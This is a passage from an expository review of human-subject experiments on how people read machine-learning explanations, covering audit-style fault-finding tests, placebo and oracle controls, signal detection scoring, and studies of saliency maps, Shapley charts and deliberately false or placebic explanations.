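Fault-finding tests most closely resemble an audit. The reader examines models one at a time, some with a planted fault and some without, and decides whether to flag each one. The researcher must decide beforehand whether the reader also has to name the fault. If a flag alone is enough, an auditor who distrusts a lender's use of income could get credit for catching a model that misuses postcode. Success with one kind of fault also may not carry over to others. For example, a reader who spots a model relying on a hospital's name in the corner of a scan may miss one that relies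 on the scanner's contrast settings.

Readers can also judge whether an explanation supports a given statement. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people explanations of models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance. The correct answer was "true" for the statement that the model used all seven health measurements and that glucose mattered most. The other statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how important each feature was but not whether increasing it would raise or lower the risk.

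The test needs both kinds of statement, because otherwise a reader who had learned nothing could look perfectly cautious by always answering "cannot infer". Of these tasks, judging statements comes closest to measuring perceptibility, because it can detect false beliefs that readers add to a correct explanation. However, all of Xuan and colleagues' explanations were correct, so their test could not show whether readers would reject a false one. A statement may also suggest a conclusion that the reader would not have drawn on her own.

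### Controls

The basic control is to have people do the task without an explanation. Hase and Bansal used each student's first round for this. By the second round, the students had already seen the examples and the test items, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A separate group that did both rounds without explanations would show how much practice contributed.

A placebo explanation controls for the effect of having something extra to read. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group got no explanation, one got an explanation based on the calculator that worked out the best age, and one got a placebo text that added no information. All three groups then faced ten new cases without help. If the placebo group had done as well as the group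 with real explanations, the content could not have been what helped. For saliency maps, a researcher could use the map of a different image as the placebo.

An oracle explanation makes the right answer as easy to see as possible. Im and colleagues drew maps by simple rules, so that most test images with the same answer had the same highlighting pattern. If readers do well with the oracle but badly with ordinary maps, the ordinary maps probably lack the information they need or present it poorly. If readers do badly with both, better maps may not help. In Im and colleagues' study, even the oracle produced no clear improvement, and participants interpreted it in widely different ways. An oracle can give the answer away, so success with one doesn't prove that the reader understands the model.

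Readers should not be told what the fault is. If a researcher makes a lender's model rely on postcode and then asks, "Does this model use postcode?", readers only have to look at the postcode bar on a chart, whereas a real auditor would first have to think of postcode. Readers also shouldn't know how many of the models are faulty, because they would then know how many to flag. Anyone who sits with readers or scores their answers shouldn't know either fact, so that they don't give hints or mark generously.

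Another control is to choose inputs on which intuition cannot help. Hase and Bansal's model classified about 81% of film reviews correctly, so on a random sample, a student who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so that this strategy would score only 50%. Shymanski and colleagues chose pensions as their subject partly because few participants knew the rules. This control suits tests of whether readers understand a model. Tests of whether readers can find faults must let them use the subject knowledge they need to recognise a spurious feature, and should include sound models that look suspicious.

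Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the scoring and the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. It matters because these studies often make many comparisons. Hase and Bansal's two main tables contain 20, and two passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would pass by chance on average. Im and colleagues made six comparisons per task and lowered their threshold to 0.83% to compensate. If the plan also specifies how readers are trained, a vendor can't later blame poor results on their training.

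### Why ratings are not evidence of understanding

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a model or find an explanation clear than to test whether they can use the explanation correctly. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies and found that 15 measured trust in the model, while only two varied how faithful the explanation was. But a good explanation should raise trust in a sound model and lower it in a faulty one. A tool that raised trust in every model would be rated highly even though it made auditors worse at their job.

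Ratings of clarity and satisfaction can miss misreadings, because people can't see their own. The auditor who subtracts the postcode bar from the estimated risk may still find the chart clear. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, participants rated placebo and real explanations as equally satisfying, although those with real explanations made smaller errors on the test. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers and saw a similar pattern. Explanatory text raised the models' stated confidence but not their accuracy.

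Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On film reviews, they estimated that a rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This gives no reason to use ratings as a measure of understanding, though it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would be willing to use a tool.

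### Hits and false alarms

Even a test with right answers can mislead if it counts only the faults that readers find. In an invented example, an auditor examines 50 faulty and 50 sound models, first without saliency maps and then with them:

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Sound models flagged | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 70% |
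| False alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Correct verdicts | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.55 | −0.26 |

With the map, the auditor found 75% more faults, but she also flagged 15 more sound models as faulty, so her total of correct verdicts didn't change. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the 75% increase.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. It assumes that each model arouses some amount of suspicion in the auditor, that these amounts follow a bell curve for sound models and another of the same width for faulty ones, and that she flags every model above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between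 them, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to flag, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52, z(0.4) is −0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84. This gives a d′ of −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59 without the map and 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 with it, compared with 0 for tossing a coin.

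The map made the auditor more suspicious but no better at telling faulty models from sound ones. If she had flagged 35 faulty models and still only 10 sound ones, d′ would have risen to 1.37. With 50 models of each kind, either estimate of d′ could easily be off by 0.5, so the small fall isn't evidence that the map made her worse, and the test is too small to rule out a moderate improvement. More suspicion may still be worth having if missing a fault is far worse than a needless investigation, but telling her "if in doubt, flag it" could have had the same effect without a map.

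*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on people checking AI-assisted work, warns that a "test that scores only hits rewards suspicion". It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The equivalent in an audit test is a sound model with an odd-looking map. In small tests, a reader may catch every fault, which makes d′ infinite. To correct for this, the paper describes adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty models, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same correction applies to false alarms. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies signal detection scoring to explanations in recommender systems, using a measure that doesn't depend on bell curves.

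### Do simplified tasks predict real performance?

Most of these tasks are simpler than real work, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations in two experiments. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. In the second, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own judgement about each meal, and 65 of them also saw explanations. Each explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

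When participants predicted the AI's answers, they scored 64% with either similar meals or ingredient lists as explanations, and most preferred the similar meals. When they made their own decisions, most preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. The simpler prediction task had not shown this difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them.

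This is a serious problem when simulation tests are used to choose tools for doctors or loan officers, but less so when the tools are for auditors. An auditor's job is to work out what the model does, so studying the explanation is part of her task. The "actual" task in Buçinca and colleagues' study was also fairly artificial, since online workers judged photographs of food. Still, an auditor with hundreds of charts and a deadline may skip explanations too, and a short test that presents one chart at a time won't show this.

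*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to use various explanations for forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and detecting data errors. The algorithms tended to do better with the explanations that helped people. This is some evidence for using such algorithms to weed out unpromising explanation methods before recruiting participants. But the human results also came from simplified tasks, so the comparison can't show how professionals would perform in an audit.

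Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should check each easy-to-run measure against people doing the job it is supposed to represent. Researchers studying audits could give the same auditors a simulation test and a set of models, some with planted faults, and see whether the auditors who best predict the models' behaviour also have the highest d′.

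## Experiments on misreading correct explanations

To measure readers' errors separately from errors in the explanation, researchers need explanations they know are correct. They can explain models so simple that anyone can check the explanation, or they can ask readers only about what a display shows, so that the answers can be checked against the display.

### Longer words look more important

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied only how people read the display. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, which an AI had supposedly classified by sentiment. Words were highlighted in red, with a deeper red for those that had mattered more to the AI. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the AI, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important").

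The experiment used no AI, and the shades of red were random. The test was still valid because it measured whether readers understood the colours as intended. Random shades also made it easier to separate the effect of word length from the effect of colour, since a real model might tend to give long words deeper colours.

No rating is the correct one for a given shade, so Schuff and colleagues didn't mark answers right or wrong. They tested whether anything besides colour changed the ratings, using an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. Leaving out interactions between factors, it describes the importance a participant perceives as

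$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + b_{\text{participant}} + b_{\text{sentence}}$$

Each f is a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data, so the effect of word length can rise and then fall. The b terms account for participants who rate everything highly and for sentences that tend to get high ratings. Six cut-off points divide the scale of η into the seven possible ratings, so the step from 1 to 2 needn't be as big as the step from 6 to 7.

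Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest the rise occurs because longer words have larger coloured boxes. The same shade received a lower rating in a long sentence than in a short one, and ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Participants also compared each word with its neighbours, so ratings depended on a word's rank within its sentence as well as its own shade.

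Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than their colour justified. They seem to have confused what influenced the AI with what would have influenced them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important. This habit is particularly bad for an auditor, who may overlook a spurious feature, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, because it seems irrelevant.

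Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentence length and the upward drift appeared in the English study with random colours and in the German one, but not with the real scores. The evidence for an effect of sentiment is weaker, because it didn't appear with the real scores and the German study didn't test for it.

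The study with real scores also compared ordinary colouring with two alternatives. One was a bar chart with a fixed-width bar for each word. The other used the earlier results to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate, and made their colours lighter or darker to compensate. The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted colours removed the upward drift but replaced the original word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. Most of the other effects remained with both alternatives.

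### What readers add to a chart

Xuan and colleagues asked 200 people to mark statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". They used models that anyone can check. About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which multiplies each health measurement by a weight and adds up the results to get a risk. The others saw explanations of a decision tree. Each participant judged four types of explanation, each presented as concerning a different disease and patient so that participants could not carry over what they had learned.

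For each type, one statement concerned something the explanation gives, and the other concerned something it leaves unspecified:

| Explanation | Tempting but unsupported conclusion | Correct on what it gives | Correct on what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface (a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary) | These two features matter most | 85% | about 24% |
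| Feature importance (a bar chart for the whole model) | Raising a feature raises the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual (the smallest change that flips the prediction) | The features that change matter most | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture (the tree or equation itself) | In the tree, the feature at the top matters most | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the approximate figures come from their regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so participants did worse than chance on three of the four types.

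Participants could barely tell whether an explanation gave them enough information to judge a statement. They chose "cannot infer" for roughly 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it was wrong. Treating the first figure as a hit rate and the second as a false alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.3, so reluctance to choose "cannot infer" doesn't fully explain their errors.

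Participants best understood the information that decision surfaces and feature importance charts provide, and rated these two types of explanation the easiest to understand. But they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Xuan and colleagues therefore call comprehension a "double-edged sword". An easy chart may give readers no reason to ask what is missing from it.

The evidence for that trade-off is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. Participants recognised the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of the other three types. But they were not significantly better at recognising the limits of model architecture, the least understood type, than those of the two easy charts. Each type was also tested with different statements, and some may have been more tempting than others. Participants who understood more of the information the explanations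 gave did not do significantly better or worse at recognising what was missing. The safer conclusion is that understanding what a chart shows doesn't stop a reader from reading too much into it.

Similarly, participants understood the information in the explanations about equally well for both models, but they were worse at recognising the explanations' limits when the model was a decision tree. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people guess more when a model looks simple.

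Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly on questions about information the explanations gave. But on questions about information the explanations left out, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who correctly answered "cannot infer". This difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for the other two types. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since a participant could use "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know". But the least confident quarter of participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times in eight compared with 1.88.

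An auditor's certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether the chart supports her conclusion. If she writes that higher debt raises an applicant's estimated risk and cites a chart of overall importance, a colleague should check the claim even if the auditor is certain of it.

### From one applicant to a general rule

Readers also make the opposite mistake, taking an explanation of one case for a rule about the whole model. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and postcode, and the four combinations below are equally common. Rents are high in postcode B, and the model estimates these risks:

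| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The auditor looks at the Shapley chart for a low earner in postcode B. If postcode comes first in the calculation, it adds nothing, because the average risk in postcode B is 0.5, the same as the overall average. If it comes after income, it adds 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The postcode bar is the average of the two, +0.1. She concludes that the lender penalises people for living in postcode B.

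For a high earner in the same postcode, the two contributions are 0 and 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the bar is −0.1. Both charts are correct, but the auditor's rule is false for half the people in postcode B. The model uses postcode, but the direction of its effect depends on income. She could have discovered this by comparing the two charts.

Her rule would have been safe if the model added a fixed amount for each postcode. Günther and colleagues make the same point about a doctor who reads a patient's Shapley value for age. Similar patients of a similar age need not have similar values, though it is natural to assume they do. Even if a plot of many patients' values rises with age, the model's prediction may not. In an additive model, by contrast, the values show exactly how the prediction changes.

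Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw a Shapley chart, a counterfactual, and curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. All nine correctly ranked the features on the Shapley chart and identified which ones had lowered the score, but four wrongly thought a bar's size and sign showed what would happen if the feature changed. Seven thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves and assumed that one applicant's curves applied to other applicants.

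*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), a conceptual paper, offers a reason for such additions. It describes a feature attribution as marking part of an input but leaving out what the model takes that part to represent and which changes to it would matter. Readers supply this information themselves. Similarly, an explanation may report a concept that the model has represented without showing what in the image led to it, and a reader may then imagine that it was the whiskers.

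After their test with 200 people, Xuan and colleagues proposed supplying the missing information in a second explanation, but this often failed in the interviews. Participants who saw all three explanations on one screen tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. One had wrongly judged importance from the curves and took the Shapley chart as confirmation because it seemed to match. A chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question didn't reliably correct earlier misreadings either.

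Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi then changed the chatbot so that it first told readers why the explanation could not answer their question. In an online study with 316 people, the new version made readers significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common each mistake is, but they show why adding charts to an audit report may not correct a mistaken reading of the first chart.

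### The same explanation in a different display

The choice of display can also affect whether readers notice a fault. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran studies in which 818 non-experts looked at explanations of loan decisions by biased models. Participants understood the decisions better and detected bias more often when the display gave each feature's contribution instead of leaving them to work it out. The gain in detecting bias was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Displays that made bias harder to notice also increased trust in equally biased models, which a provider could exploit.

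In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied how people judge whether a saliency map matches an object in a photograph. They displayed Grad-CAM maps in three ways: as a heatmap, as contour lines, or as a mask that shows only the areas above a cut-off. Each of the 90 participants saw one kind of display and judged 60 images. For each image, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different settings and selected every version that captured the object well.

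Zhao and colleagues chose maps that matched the objects poorly. Some covered the object and a lot of background, while others covered only part of the object. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map was too large and 2.41 when it was too small. They accepted more versions of the large maps when these were drawn as contours (4.24) or heatmaps (3.90) than when they were drawn as masks (2.63). Participants may have discounted the fainter areas of the contours and heatmaps, whereas in a mask all areas look the same.

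This tolerance could lead an auditor to miss a problem with a model. If a map covers both a skin lesion and the ruler beside it, the model may be relying on the ruler, but an auditor who is satisfied because the map includes the lesion will overlook this. The instructions may have encouraged such tolerance, because two of the three criteria that participants had to apply rewarded covering the object or its most characteristic parts, and only one penalised going outside it. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the map matched the object, so their results don't show what participants believed about the model.

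Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, varied only the colours of heatmaps. They propose a model called CUE, for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations, in which a reader perceives a display, then comprehends its content, then interprets it. If the model is right, a display that is hard to see should also be harder to comprehend and interpret. They tested this by asking 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Everyone saw three colour schemes: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scheme called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies.

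Accuracy was 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although participants' average confidence was 73%. Neither the colour scheme nor visual impairment made a significant difference to accuracy, but participants with impairments reported less confidence and more effort. Labarta and colleagues measured these gaps on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that every unimpaired participant gave a more favourable rating than every impaired one. The gap in confidence was 0.30 with blue-white-red, 0.46 with Cividis and 0.52 with Coolwarm. Cividis, the scheme designed for accessibility, therefore had a larger confidence gap than blue-white-red, an ordinary scheme.

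Labarta and colleagues take this as support for CUE, since the colours changed how people experienced the explanations. The test can't show whether colours also affect understanding, because nearly everyone was guessing and a poor colour scheme could hardly lower their accuracy. They also didn't check that the heatmaps were faithful, so participants may have failed because the maps lacked the information they needed. The results give stronger support for having auditors with impaired colour vision try out a display before relying on it than for the claim that readers misinterpret correct heatmaps.

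### Would technical readers do better?

Most participants in these experiments were lay people, and auditors may do better. The studies contain some evidence on whether they would, though none tested a group of experts.

In the test with 200 people, 61 had studied or worked in STEM. They correctly answered an average of 2.74 of the four questions about what the explanations gave, compared with 2.46 for everyone else. Their advantage on questions about what the explanations left out was not statistically significant. More educated participants did better on both kinds of question, but among those with a STEM background, more education was associated with lower scores on what the explanations gave. People who read graphs well also scored slightly lower on those questions. Xuan and colleagues can say little about the effect of machine learning knowledge, because 158 participants had none or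 almost none and only seven rated theirs as moderate.

Labarta and colleagues' participants claimed much more experience with explainable AI, which about 58% described as intermediate or advanced. Labarta and colleagues don't report accuracy by experience, but the overall accuracy limits how much experience can have helped. If the other 42% were guessing, the experienced participants averaged about 52%. This is weak evidence about auditors, since crowdworkers may overstate their experience and the heatmaps may have been uninformative.

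Zhao and colleagues found no significant differences between 41 college students and 49 online participants with degrees, but acknowledge that machine-learning researchers might read the maps differently. Schuff and colleagues tested only lay people. Outside the laboratory, Wang and colleagues found that many published business studies treated SHAP or LIME output as evidence about the world, which is some evidence that expertise doesn't prevent over-reading.

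The participants also had very little training. For the feature importance chart, Xuan and colleagues correctly told them that a higher value meant a more important factor, but not that the chart leaves out the direction of the effect. Many of the errors in the two studies led by Xuan come from not knowing what a tool computes, and an auditor who knows this might avoid them. Such knowledge is less likely to stop a large coloured box from looking important. Schuff and colleagues recommend testing each kind of saliency display on its intended readers, with the task they will perform, before trusting it.

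## Experiments with explanations that are partly or wholly false

People draw wrong conclusions even from correct explanations, and auditors also have to read wrong explanations, which rarely show any sign of being wrong. To test whether readers notice the errors, researchers deliberately put false statements in explanations, so the researchers know which parts a reader should not believe.

### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

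Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the accuracy of a heatmap and measured how well 200 people could predict an AI's decisions from it. Earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, and often used pictures, so people could find the answer just by looking. Baer and colleagues wanted a task in which readers had only the explanation to help them.

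The researchers used time series drawn as curves of 200 points. Each curve started as a random walk, a line that moves up and down in small random steps. They then added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points wide, at a random position. Since the random walk has peaks and valleys of similar size, nobody could easily tell from the curve alone which peak or valley determined the class. The heatmap marked the place but didn't show whether it held a peak or a valley, so readers still had to look at the highlighted part of the curve and work out the rule.

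The "AI" was a fixed rule, not a trained model, and always answered A for an added peak and B for an added valley. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could set each map's correctness exactly by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, 21 of the region's 30 points lay on the peak or valley and nine on the meaningless stretch beside it. If they had used a trained model, they could not have known for certain what it relied on, so they could not have said that a map was 85% correct. Any mistakes by the model would also have affected the results. The researchers added noise and smoothed the maps to resemble the output of a real tool, and the maps looked equally sharp at every level of correctness.

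Each participant saw maps of only one level. They predicted the class in 20 practice trials, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then in 20 test trials without feedback. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on average.

| Correctness of the map | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
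| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when the maps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were perfect, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and a further test ruled out a drop of ten percentage points or more (two extra errors in 20 trials) between those two levels.

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated fall was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7, so the loss could be three extra errors in 20 or none. This uncertainty matters when choosing between tools, because Baer and colleagues think real methods may well differ by about this much.

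They interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A steady decline in performance that stops at 50%, the level of guessing, is a simpler interpretation and fits about as well. Readers' performance fell by similar amounts when correctness dropped from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points), and by then it was so close to guessing that it could not fall much further. On both interpretations, a map that was 70% correct was almost useless for this task.

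Participants also fell into two clusters, which the averages don't show. With perfect maps, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many of the others stayed near 50%. With 70% and 55% maps, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the map therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. Nobody knows why so many people failed with perfect maps. When asked what the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap, saying for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Some of them may never have looked at the curve underneath.

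Even people who predicted the model well often couldn't state its rule. With perfect maps, only 14 of 51 people mentioned local peaks or valleys, and 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Of the 23 who scored at least 80%, 12 named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have recognised a shape they couldn't put into words. But an auditor has to write down her findings, and these results suggest she could pass a forward simulation test and still file a false statement about the model.

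With less accurate maps, some of the wrong answers may have accurately described the highlighted area. A shifted map covers part of the peak and part of the slope next to it, so someone who read the map correctly could still be misled by the false part and conclude that the AI looks for slopes.

Readers only partly noticed that something was wrong. With perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% maps, 40% still agreed, and with 55% maps, 37% did, although both groups performed close to chance and the practice trials had shown them their mistakes.

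Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only when the maps were perfect. On five questions about understanding, helpfulness and similar qualities, the correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 in that group and mostly near zero in the others. In the 70% and 55% groups, this is partly because nearly everyone was guessing, so their accuracy varied little. Guessing can't be the whole reason, because scores still varied widely in the 85% group. Within the perfect-map group, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among people who scored at least 80% and close to zero among the rest. Perhaps people could judge how well they were doing only if they had found a rule that worked. The evidence for this is weak, because a correlation from a group of about 50 people can easily be off by 0.28.

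Every participant had a map, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% map misled readers or merely failed to help them. It is also unclear where real tools would fall on this scale, because their scores depend on how faithfulness is measured.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI. They used a short test to sort participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. For each of 12 birds, participants named the species, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. By design, the AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. Half of the explanations in each group of six were incorrect.

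Some participants read a sentence about the bird's markings. Morrison and colleagues counted the sentence as incorrect if it misdescribed the species the AI had named. Other participants saw the three photographs that a similarity search had ranked closest to the new photograph. These counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named.

Non-experts scored 48.8% when the explanations were correct sentences and 42.9% when the sentences were incorrect. When the explanations were photographs, they scored 49.3% with matching ones and 36.7% with mismatched ones. Copying the AI's answer every time would have given a score of 50%, about the same as non-experts achieved with correct explanations. Mismatched photographs made them less willing to accept the AI's right answers, and they usually had no better answer of their own.

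Mismatched photographs sometimes helped experts. When an expert's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't show the species the AI had named, but only 29% of the time if they saw three photographs that did. Whether the explanation said "definitely" or "might be" made no significant difference to how persuasive it was.

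In this experiment, a "correct" explanation is one that agrees with the AI's answer, whether or not it faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. The mismatched photographs were real results of the similarity search. Three photographs of three different species could be a true sign that the AI had little basis for its answer, and it would then be sensible for readers to trust the answer less. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react when an explanation conflicts with an answer than of whether they can spot an explanation that misdescribes the model.

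Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested whether false explanations still do harm after people stop using the AI. They had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, 12 with one of four kinds of help, and six more alone, then described each style in their own words.

The AI's answers were always right. A language model wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones justified the answer with features of the other styles. Spitzer and colleagues chose features visible in the picture, so that participants could not spot the error just by looking at the building.

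| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from first six buildings | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

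While they had help, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones. Every error in these groups came from rejecting a correct answer, so the incorrect explanations made some people doubt correct answers. However, people shown incorrect explanations did about as well as people who saw only the AI's answer.

The evidence of harm afterwards is weak. The two explanation groups differed by 9.2 points when they worked alone again (p = 0.085). Spitzer and colleagues called this difference significant in an early version of the paper, but later concluded that the data didn't support their hypothesis. The group with correct explanations was already nearly seven points ahead on the first six buildings, so most of the gap was there from the start. The two groups improved by similar amounts from their starting points.

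The written descriptions are better evidence. People who had read incorrect explanations scored significantly lower on them than people who had seen only the AI's answers, but not significantly lower than people who had read correct explanations or had no help. A language model scored the descriptions, and it agreed well with two human coders. People who had read incorrect explanations could sort buildings about as well as those who had seen only the answers, but they were worse at describing what distinguishes the styles. An auditor's report consists of such descriptions, and she might base them on machine-written accounts of a model's internals, some of which are also false. The study took participants only about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the damage lasts.

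### Explanations with nothing in them

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 online workers pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. Participants had to say which would be more accurate in use. The right answer was always the New York model, because the researchers measured accuracy on New York listings.

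For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the most important features. Depending on the group, the bars came from SHAP, from the weights of one of two simple linear models (called ridge and lasso regression), or, as a placebo, from a random number generator. Half of the groups saw models that used 19 numerical features, and the others saw models with eight more, most of them categories. These are the shares of correct choices:

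| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |

People who saw random bars, which contain no information about either model, were still right 60% of the time with 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the bars and chose the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy gives the right answer in six of the ten trials with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, close to the random groups' scores.

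SHAP's 69.5% was almost 20 points better than guessing, but about nine points better than the placebo. With 19 features, the gain over the placebo was three points. With 27 features, people who saw ridge charts did worse than people who saw the placebo's random bars. The reason is unclear because the ridge and lasso charts described different models from the SHAP charts, so the groups differed in more than the charts they saw. The experiment shows that its participants, who were novices, gained little from real charts. It doesn't show whether they believed the random bars, because nobody asked them.

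Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked people about their beliefs. They took the idea of a placebic explanation, one that tells the listener nothing, from a psychology experiment in which someone asked to go first at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

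Eiband and colleagues invited 30 people with a background in information technology to plan a diet for their mother with an app. The app only simulated personal recommendations. Ten people got no explanations and ten got real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten got placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

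| Agreed with the statement | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| They understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

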